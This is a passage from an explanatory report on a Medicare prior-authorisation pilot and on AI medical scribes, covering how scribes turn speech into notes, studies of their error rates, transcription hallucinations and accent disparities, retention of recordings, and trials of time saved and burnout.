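Medicare spent about $2 billion on the pilot's other services in 2024. If the six states account for a fifth of this spending, the same as their share of patients, a 15% to 20% fall in use would save roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. The net saving would be smaller, because CMS would have to pay the contractors and cover any treatment that patients received instead. The new price for skin substitutes is therefore likely to save far more than the pilot, without any review of individual patients.

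### Expansion and the fight in Congress

CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in future years. According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 discusses adding air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria. With such an expansion, Joan's scan could need approval even in traditional Medicare. These are only ideas so far. But some of these services would require urgent decisions, and several contractors struggled to meet a three-day deadline even for care that CMS had chosen because it could wait.

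Opponents in Congress have tried to defund the pilot and to repeal it. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law that President Trump signed in February 2026.

On 12 May the GAO concluded that the document launching the pilot was a rule, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. It found that the document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The GAO's conclusion allowed a vote under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule without the risk of a Senate filibuster. The GAO did not assess whether the contractors' decisions were correct.

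Democrats introduced repeal resolutions on 20 May. In June they pressed CMS for more data, as Olsen reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026). In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the repeal, according to Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026).

Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June, the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee approved another spending bill that would ban federal spending on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that kept the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to include the ban in its replacement, as Hanson notes. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. To repeal the pilot, they would still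 need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, but the president may find it harder to veto a funding ban inside a large spending bill than a separate repeal.

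## How do dictation software and AI scribes turn speech into a clinical note?

Dictation software types a note that the doctor composes aloud, while an AI scribe uses a language model to select what to record from the doctor's conversation with the patient. If Joan's doctor dictates "eight weeks of physiotherapy without benefit", the dictation software may get a word wrong, but it won't omit the phrase as unimportant, which an AI scribe might do.

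### Errors in dictated notes

Some doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. Others send the software's text to a professional transcriptionist, who edits it and returns it for signature. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues checked 217 notes produced the second way against the original recordings. Doctors at two US health systems had dictated the notes in 2016.

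| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 7.8% |

An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care. Some errors were easy to spot, such as "layman will try therapy" for "lamotrigine therapy". Others still made sense, such as "the patient did agree" for "the patient disagreed with this recommendation", or verapamil, a heart drug, for Rapamune, a transplant drug. In one note, the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed" from an order for the opioid oxycodone every four hours, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

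Software has improved since 2016, so the 7.4 is probably too high for today's products. But the 7.8% may be too low for doctors who dictate straight into the record, because no transcriptionist corrects their notes. Transcriptionists cut clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and the doctors then cut them to 21.

### From conversation to draft

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes a scribe as a series of steps, each working only from the previous step's output. An early mistake can therefore pass through the whole system.

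A microphone records the sound of the visit. If the doctor raises a patient's leg and sees her wince, the scribe has no record of it unless someone describes it aloud. In the study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, family doctors had to add examination findings by hand because they had not described them aloud in enough detail. Even with these additions, the notes recorded fewer symptoms than notes the doctors wrote themselves.

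Speech recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript. It picks the words that best fit the sound and the patterns of language in its training data, so it may replace an unclear drug name with a more common one. Short replies are especially hard to transcribe. According to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, software misrecognised or missed more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. These are sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain.

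The software also has to work out who is speaking. Suppose Joan's daughter comes to the visit and says, "I had a blood clot after my operation." If the software attributes the sentence to Joan, her note will wrongly include a history of blood clots, even though every word of the transcript is correct. The software can also mistake a doctor's question for a patient's statement.

Next, a large language model selects material from the transcript and drafts the note. Microsoft says that notes from its scribe, Dragon Copilot, document only the "medically relevant information" in the recording. The model may misjudge what is relevant, state a tentative diagnosis as a certainty, or add an unmentioned finding that often accompanies the others.

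The drafting step can also hide earlier mistakes. A doctor who sees "layman will try therapy" in a dictated note knows something is wrong. A language model could turn the same phrase into a fluent sentence about a patient who has agreed to try therapy, with no sign that a drug is missing. But a language model can use context to repair a transcript. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of ten systems on dictated orthodontic records. An experimental system that added a language model had a word error rate of 3.7%, compared with 5.4% for the best commercial product and about 6% for professional human transcription.

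A template lists the headings the note needs. If there is a heading for reflexes, the model may write "normal" even though the doctor never tested them. Some products also suggest billing codes based on the note, so Joan's false history of blood clots could reach her insurer as a diagnosis.

Finally, the doctor edits and signs the draft. She was in the room, so she can correct it from memory, but a missing fact is harder to notice than a false one. Once she signs, other clinicians will treat any remaining mistake as her own statement.

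Some companies add an automatic check before the doctor sees the draft. Nabla (2024), a scribe company, says it splits each note into single facts and uses a language model to look for proof of each one in the transcript and the patient's other information. This could catch an invented reflex test, but it is less likely to catch the false history of blood clots, because the transcript appears to confirm it.

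### What word error rate misses

Engineers calculate the word error rate like this:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N × 100%

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, dropped and added words, and N is the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

Suppose Joan says these 50 words:

"The pain in my back started three months ago and now it runs down my left leg. I did eight weeks of physio and it did not help. I have no chest pain and no trouble breathing. I take a blood thinner every morning and painkillers when it gets bad."

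If the software drops only the "no" before "chest pain", D is 1 and the word error rate is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, but anyone reading the transcript would think Joan has chest pain. If it instead drops all four uses of "and", the rate is 8%, but the meaning is unchanged.

Real transcripts have the same problem. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to rate the medical impact of errors in 298 patient statements from real telephone calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations with family doctors. Word error rate and other standard measures were only weakly related to the clinicians' ratings.

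Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested how such errors affect the note. They ran 272 simulated consultations through a speech recogniser and a language model, then repeated the test with background noise. Steady noise, such as office or traffic noise, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe outputs. In one small but serious error, the amount a patient could climb before feeling breathless changed from "3 or 4 flights of stairs" to "three or four steps". Another language model graded the outputs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

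One alternative is to count only errors in medical terms. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Its score would include an error where the software swapped one drug for another, but would probably miss the error in Joan's transcript, because the words "chest pain" are still there.

Ellis and colleagues instead trained a language model to rate the medical impact of each error. Its ratings matched the clinicians' final ratings in 90% of 50 test cases. However, someone has to prepare a correct transcript from the recording for the model to use as a comparison.

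### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes write whole sentences when nobody is speaking. Many recognisers have a component that works like a language model, predicting the next word from the sound and the words so far. When the sound provides little information, this component may write whatever text is most likely.

The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips from research interviews through it in spring 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those included content that the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, false claims about people or made-up health conditions. The 38% also includes transcripts that ended with "Thank you for watching!", as if the interview were an online video.

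By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips that had produced invented text still did so. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the same clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper invented text for them, so the other systems may invent text for different clips.

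Later tests show the problem is more widespread. The study *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's product, tested recognisers on noise that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote something for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. A system the researchers had trained to recognise uncertain sound wrote something for 4.5%.

Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that its large-v3 version wrote words for 26 of 42 clips (61.9%) of background hum without speech, and for 97% of 600 music clips. Clinic visits also have stretches without speech, such as when the doctor listens to the patient's lungs. These results overstate the risk in products that detect and remove silence before transcription.

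Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, adapted for Malay and trained on non-speech sounds, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recognised only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli got better results by also training Whisper on recordings of a voice speaking the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for nearly half of a larger set of real recordings without speech.

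Nabla's scribe uses a modified version of Whisper. In October 2024 the company said it had trained the model on 7,000 hours of medical visits to suppress hallucinations, and that users had never reported them as a significant problem. The lack of such reports is weak evidence, because doctors can report only the errors they notice.

### Differences between speakers

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine speech recognisers on recordings of people reading aloud. All nine had a higher word error rate for Black Americans than for any other ethnic group, even though everyone in that part of the test read the same sentences. The size of the gap varied between recognisers.

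| Speakers | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Black Americans | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| People with Indian accents (separate recordings) | 19.0% | 7.8% |

The difference between Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR's error rate is three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, but it is lower than Whisper's for both groups. A hospital that looked only at the size of the gap would choose Whisper, the less accurate recogniser.

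Much of Whisper's difficulty with Indian accents came from added words, about 10 for every 100 spoken. Some were endless repetitions, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". The five newer recognisers built around large language models each added fewer than 3.1 words per 100.

Error rates are much higher in ordinary conversation. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home nursing visits in which one Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The study tested transcripts, not finished notes, so it doesn't show how much of this difference would reach the medical record.

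Speech impairments cause even more errors. In earlier studies cited by *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), word error rates often exceeded 30% for people with moderate dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech, and 60% for people with severe dysarthria. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of clips from others. Longer pauses may explain the difference, since 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia contained no speech, against 15% for the others.

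Accuracy also varies by language. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. It got fewer than 15% of characters wrong in 35 languages. A version adapted for Malay matched its accuracy in English but stayed below 15% in only two languages. A hospital therefore can't rely on an English test if many of its patients speak other languages.

Patients who switch languages during a visit may also get worse notes, as they did in *Ambient scribe in general practice*. Interpreters can introduce errors too. In the simulated English and Spanish visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes, which even a perfect transcript would not prevent.

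### What happens to the recording

An AI scribe produces a recording, a transcript and a draft before the doctor signs the final note. If someone later finds a mistake in the note, whether they can trace its cause depends on which of these files still exist.

| Files that still exist | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Signed note only | Whether the note conflicts with other records or people's memories |
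| Note and draft | Whether the mistake was in the draft or the doctor introduced it |
| Note, draft and transcript | Whether the language model introduced the mistake or the transcript already contained it |
| All of these and the recording | Whether the software misheard the patient or the patient really said it |

Suppose Joan's note records chest pain, but she insists she denied having any. If the transcript reads "I have chest pain", only the recording can show whether the software dropped a "no".

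Companies keep these files for different lengths of time. Microsoft keeps Dragon Copilot's recordings and transcripts for up to 90 days, and dictated speech and text for 180 days. According to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, nurses can't play back the recordings, and can see transcripts only while they are working on the record. In 2024, Nabla did not store recordings by default, but a clinician could keep one if the employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

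Recordings contain intimate conversations, and Nabla argues that keeping them all would create more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* advises that organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

However, an approved note can be wrong. A false history of blood clots might go unnoticed until Joan needs another operation years later, long after the recording was deleted. GAO points out that deleting recordings also makes it harder to measure how often a scribe is wrong. With patients' consent, a hospital could keep a random sample of recordings until independent reviewers have compared them with the signed notes. This would let the hospital estimate the scribe's error rate without storing every conversation, but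 it would help Joan only if her visit was in the sample.

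## How often are AI-written visit notes wrong?

Researchers have found errors in 6% to 97% of the visit notes that AI scribes draft, depending on the study. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error and who judged it, though scribes also differ in quality. Most of the studies examined drafts that no clinician had yet corrected, so their rates don't apply to signed notes.

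### What scribes leave out

Omissions are the most common errors clinicians find when they check AI drafts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. They checked each note against a list of key facts from the visit, such as symptoms, drugs and the treatment plan. On average, the scribes missed or misreported 26.3% of the facts, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors.

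The free product missed or misreported 46.1% of the facts, compared with an average of 21.3% for the others. Only 35.8% of the facts appeared correctly in all five scribes' notes, so a hospital can't assume that one product has the same weak points as another.

Two clinicians rated the harm each error could cause. They found an average of 3.0 errors per note with the potential for moderate or severe harm, or 2.2 when the free scribe was excluded. Across the 70 notes, 13 errors could have led to severe harm or death. Nine of these involved omissions. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The worst error concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start an antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would depend on confirming an infection.

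Doctors who rated drafts of their own visits reported fewer problems. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They checked 356 drafts and scored the risk from each error from 0 to 5.

| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the risk scored 4 or 5 |
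|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased content | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About a third of the drafts (32%) had at least one error that posed some risk, and 5.3% had one that scored 4 or 5. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious. In one draft the scribe wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and in another it added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

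If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had such an error, the scribe produced about 400 such drafts in two months. However, the 356 rated drafts were not a random sample. Most doctors rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team had asked for, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to volunteer. The doctors also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they would have missed an omission if they had forgotten the same detail.

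### What scribes make up

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of invented content, in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British family doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared each note with the transcript 12 times, usually looking for one type of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%). Many describe the same mistake as another finding, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct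 errors.

The five largest groups contain more than half of the findings.

| Type of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | A note gives half the paracetamol dose that the doctor prescribed |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | A note includes advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
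| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examinations that never took place | 42 | A note of a telephone call has a physical examination section describing a rash |

Some of these problems are specific to certain products. All 53 missing diagnoses came from one scribe, and the false examinations came from the other two, in only 10 consultations. The test also made invented identities more likely, because the scribes had no access to patient records, which normally supply a name and sex. Without the identity and date errors, the share of faulty notes falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

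A detail that an AI scribe invents can be as dangerous as one it leaves out. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. This error could stop another clinician from giving aspirin for a suspected heart attack. In another consultation, the doctor mentioned a thumb splint but immediately changed the plan to an arm brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received. Kuhn lists this among the predictable faults of scribes, which may keep a statement after the speaker has corrected it.

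Fox and colleagues graded 77% of the findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. That percentage doesn't apply to all scribe errors, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the minor ones.

### Why the figures disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they use different units. Suppose the draft of Joan's note has 30 sentences. It leaves out her physiotherapy and vitamin tablets, and it includes a reflex test that the doctor never did. An expert's list of 40 key facts from the visit includes both missing facts.

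| What a researcher might count | Result for Joan's note |
|---|---|
| Notes with at least one error | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentences with invented content | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Key facts missing | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Errors that are omissions | 2 of 3 (67%) |

If the researcher decides that the vitamins don't matter, omissions fall from two-thirds of the errors to half, although the note is the same.

The lowest published figures are often rates per sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Pimenta (2025) reports that 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. This rate is not directly comparable with the 31.3% figure, which is a share of notes. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably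 lower because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. Pimenta works for Tortus, a London company that makes an AI scribe.

The threshold for what counts as an error matters even more. Fox and colleagues had a model review the same 1,295 possible errors from 115 of their notes twice, under different instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and the broad one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

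| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Broad | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%, and changing the model under the strict instruction roughly doubled it. The 31.3% therefore depends heavily on using Claude Opus 5 as the reviewer and on the instructions it received. It is close to the 32% in the Davis pilot, but the standards differ so much that the match is probably a coincidence.

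The threshold also affects which errors seem most common. Under the strict instruction, the models upheld 24.6% of the alleged fabrications but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. A reviewer can check an invented fact against the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The models also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a clinician would not have looked there. This helps explain why omissions make up 23% of the errors in this study and 76% in Anderson and colleagues' study. The gap almost disappears when researchers count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in the Davis pilot.

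Human review doesn't settle how often the notes are wrong. In research cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of an AI scribe's notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Henry Bergman and colleagues, who did the research, all work for the company that makes the scribe. In a separate study by Bergman and others, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether alleged errors were real.

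Fox and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they asked two doctors to check their results. One, who co-wrote the study, agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and the other, an independent clinician, agreed with all 12 that she saw. But they also accepted as genuine all 13 possible errors that the models had rejected. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown an alleged error.

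### How far to trust the studies

The study by Fox and colleagues covers the newest products and has the most open method, but it was done at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI and could gain customers from worries about scribe errors. The researchers published their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the work, but they did not publish the scribes' notes. Claude Opus 5 proposed the errors and helped judge them, so the count would leave out any error it can't detect.

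Anderson and colleagues worked for a university and a hospital research centre, and used human judges. Their study's main weakness is its age, since they tested the scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. The Davis pilot is even older, but it is the only one of these studies with real patients. Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026. Nobody has applied the same standard to old and new versions of the scribes, so the high error rate Fox and colleagues found doesn't show that scribes have failed to improve.

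A reasonable estimate is that a sceptical reviewer would find an error in roughly a quarter to a third of unedited drafts, and that the treating doctor would see a serious risk in about one in twenty. Both figures could be quite wrong for a particular clinic. Simulated visits are tidier than real ones, which probably makes the scribes look more accurate, while the missing patient records make them look less accurate.

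Hospitals that buy scribes have the same problem. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no standard way to calculate one. The scribe company DeepScribe advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted only major or critical gaps as failures. A buyer would learn more by asking several suppliers to write up the same recordings and having the same clinicians check all the notes.

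### Are clinicians' own notes better?

The error rate of AI scribes is hard to interpret without knowing how often the people they replace make errors. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides care for US military veterans, made the most direct comparison. Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. The clinicians were doctors, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note without knowing whether an AI scribe or a clinician wrote it. They gave up to 5 points for each of ten qualities, for a maximum of 50.

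The clinicians scored higher in every case. The figures below appear in *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026).

| Visit | Sound | Clinicians | Scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Doctor and patient in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure | Clear | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
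| New patient | Both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The gaps for the two visits with accents could be due to chance. The noisy visit accounts for more than half of the total difference, and without it the average gap falls from 8.6 points to 4.9. But the scribes also did worse in the heart failure visit, where the sound was clear, so noise can't explain the whole difference.

The scribes scored lower on all ten qualities. The largest gaps were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness (HealthDay, 2026). The gap was 0.9 for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias. Missing information was therefore a bigger problem than invented information, as in the test by Anderson and colleagues. But Fox and colleagues, who used a strict standard, upheld more additions than omissions.

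These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show how many notes contained an error. The rating scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 test of an earlier version of the scale, in which two ratings of the same emergency department note were almost unrelated. Using six raters per note reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The comparison also favoured the clinicians, who didn't have to write their notes during a busy clinic. It didn't test the usual arrangement, in which a clinician corrects the scribe's draft. Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined the edited note that enters the record.

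Erin Palm and colleagues, who all had ties to the company that makes the scribe, compared AI and doctors' notes on the same visits and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors'. The doctors' 20% suggests that the reviewers interpreted "hallucination" broadly. The reviewers still preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%, and found them more thorough, the opposite of the VHA result. Length may explain some of that preference. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' in most sections but contained more substantive information in only two, signs and the treatment plan.

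Notes from older methods contain serious errors too. Anderson and colleagues point out that clinically significant errors in dictated notes can remain after review by both a transcriptionist and a doctor. They also cite error rates between 4.8% and 71% for signed dictated notes, so error rates were hard to measure even before AI scribes.

Pharmacy Business reports a survey in which 23% of adults had noticed something wrong or missing in their ordinary medical records. Of these, 26% had found incorrect personal details and 16% incorrect information about their medication. These figures cover whole records built up over years, so they can't be compared with a rate per visit. But they show that the kinds of errors Fox and colleagues found most often also occur in records presumably written mostly by people.

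Clinicians did better than AI scribes in the VHA study, but the conditions were artificial. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a report by the official patient watchdog, Healthwatch England, concludes that it is still unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians.

### Checks by public bodies

Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending 20 of them to doctors in 2024 (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Each scribe wrote up two simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. The province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, later reviewed the results. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, all 20 approved scribes had a problem in at least one of their two notes. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Spence said that 60%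 of the approved scribes had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

Two notes per product are too few to show much about any one scribe. If all 20 scribes were equally likely to hallucinate, a rate of about 26% per note would result in nine of them hallucinating at least once in two notes. That is more than twice the rate the Davis doctors reported in the same year, though the Ontario evaluators may have used a lower threshold.

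The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticises the province for approving products despite these errors, and for not properly checking whether they treated patients differently. Reevely's *Ontario civil servants routinely use unapproved AI* (2026) reports that accuracy was worth only 4% of the points in the selection process, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A scribe could therefore score zero for accuracy and lose only 4% of the points, so the province's approval was little evidence that a product wrote accurate notes.

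Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust, evaluated four AI scribes in live hospital use. Fox and colleagues report that accuracy varied more with the type of clinical work than with the choice of product. A scribe that does well in a quiet clinic may therefore do badly on a ward.

### Errors that patients have reported

Healthwatch England collected 44 accounts of AI scribes from members of the public, including several from patients who had noticed errors a clinician had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it, but the patient called the experience traumatising.

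Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes other cases from the watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The patient was left believing the damage was there. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth recorded advice the doctor had never given, to continue taking Prozac.

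Similar mistakes can damage a patient's reputation. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a woman who had agreed to AI transcription later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

These accounts document false records and distress, but not physical injuries. They can't show how common such errors are, because the patients chose to come forward and others may never have read their notes. An injury years later could be hard to trace to a scribe.

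## Do AI scribes save clinicians time and reduce burnout?

In controlled studies, AI scribes saved clinicians between almost no time and about 20 minutes a day. They also seem to reduce burnout (exhaustion and detachment from prolonged stress at work) by more than these small time savings would explain.

### Randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla's scribe or carry on as usual. They did this at random so that enthusiasts wouldn't all end up in one group. The trial covered about 72,000 visits between November 2024 and January 2025.

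Doctors in the Nabla group cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. The DAX group's saving was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. These averages include every doctor in each group, although doctors used DAX in only 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%.

On a scale from 0 to 4, self-reported work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the control group, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance.

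A team at the University of Wisconsin tested a scribe from another company, Abridge, in a stepped-wedge trial, where everyone eventually gets the tool, but in a random order. Researchers compare people who already have it with those still waiting, and adjust for changes over time that affect both. The team chose this design because it was impractical to give everyone the scribe at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*.

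*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) lasted 24 weeks and involved 66 clinicians in two states. Of these, 48 were doctors and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who also diagnose and treat patients. The results appeared in NEJM AI, which also published the UCLA trial.

Clinicians using ambient AI scribes spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes.

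Trials from 2026 compare AI scribes with each other. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), a randomised crossover trial at Duke University, doctors tried two scribes. Burnout fell with both, but one saved more time and doctors were more satisfied with it. This kind of trial is better evidence about which product to buy than about whether to buy one. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists another crossover trial from 2026, which compared DAX and Abridge in an emergency department, but only 18 participants completed it.

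### Minutes per visit and per day

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), is observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who received a scribe and those who did not. For every 8 hours of scheduled patients, a scribe reduced documentation by 16 minutes and total time in the electronic record by 13.4 minutes. Clinicians at four of the five systems chose whether to have a scribe, so other differences between the groups could explain some of these reductions.

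Most studies measure time from the record system's logs, which may not capture all the work. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers instead timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 minutes without it.

The studies report their results in different units. To compare them, suppose Joan's doctor sees 16 patients in a day of half-hour appointments.

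| Study | Saving per visit | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 23 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | No clear saving | No clear saving |
| Afshar and Baumann | 81 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 60 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Tan and Heng | 48 seconds | 13 minutes |

The results of the UCLA trial and the JAMA study are closer than they look. Nabla reduced documentation time by 9.5% in the UCLA trial, and Rotenstein and colleagues found a 10% reduction in the JAMA study. But the UCLA doctors started from about four and a half minutes per note, while the clinicians in the JAMA study started from 2.7 hours of documentation per 8 scheduled hours, or ten minutes per half-hour visit. The JAMA study evidently used a broader measure of documentation.

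### Why before-and-after studies find larger savings

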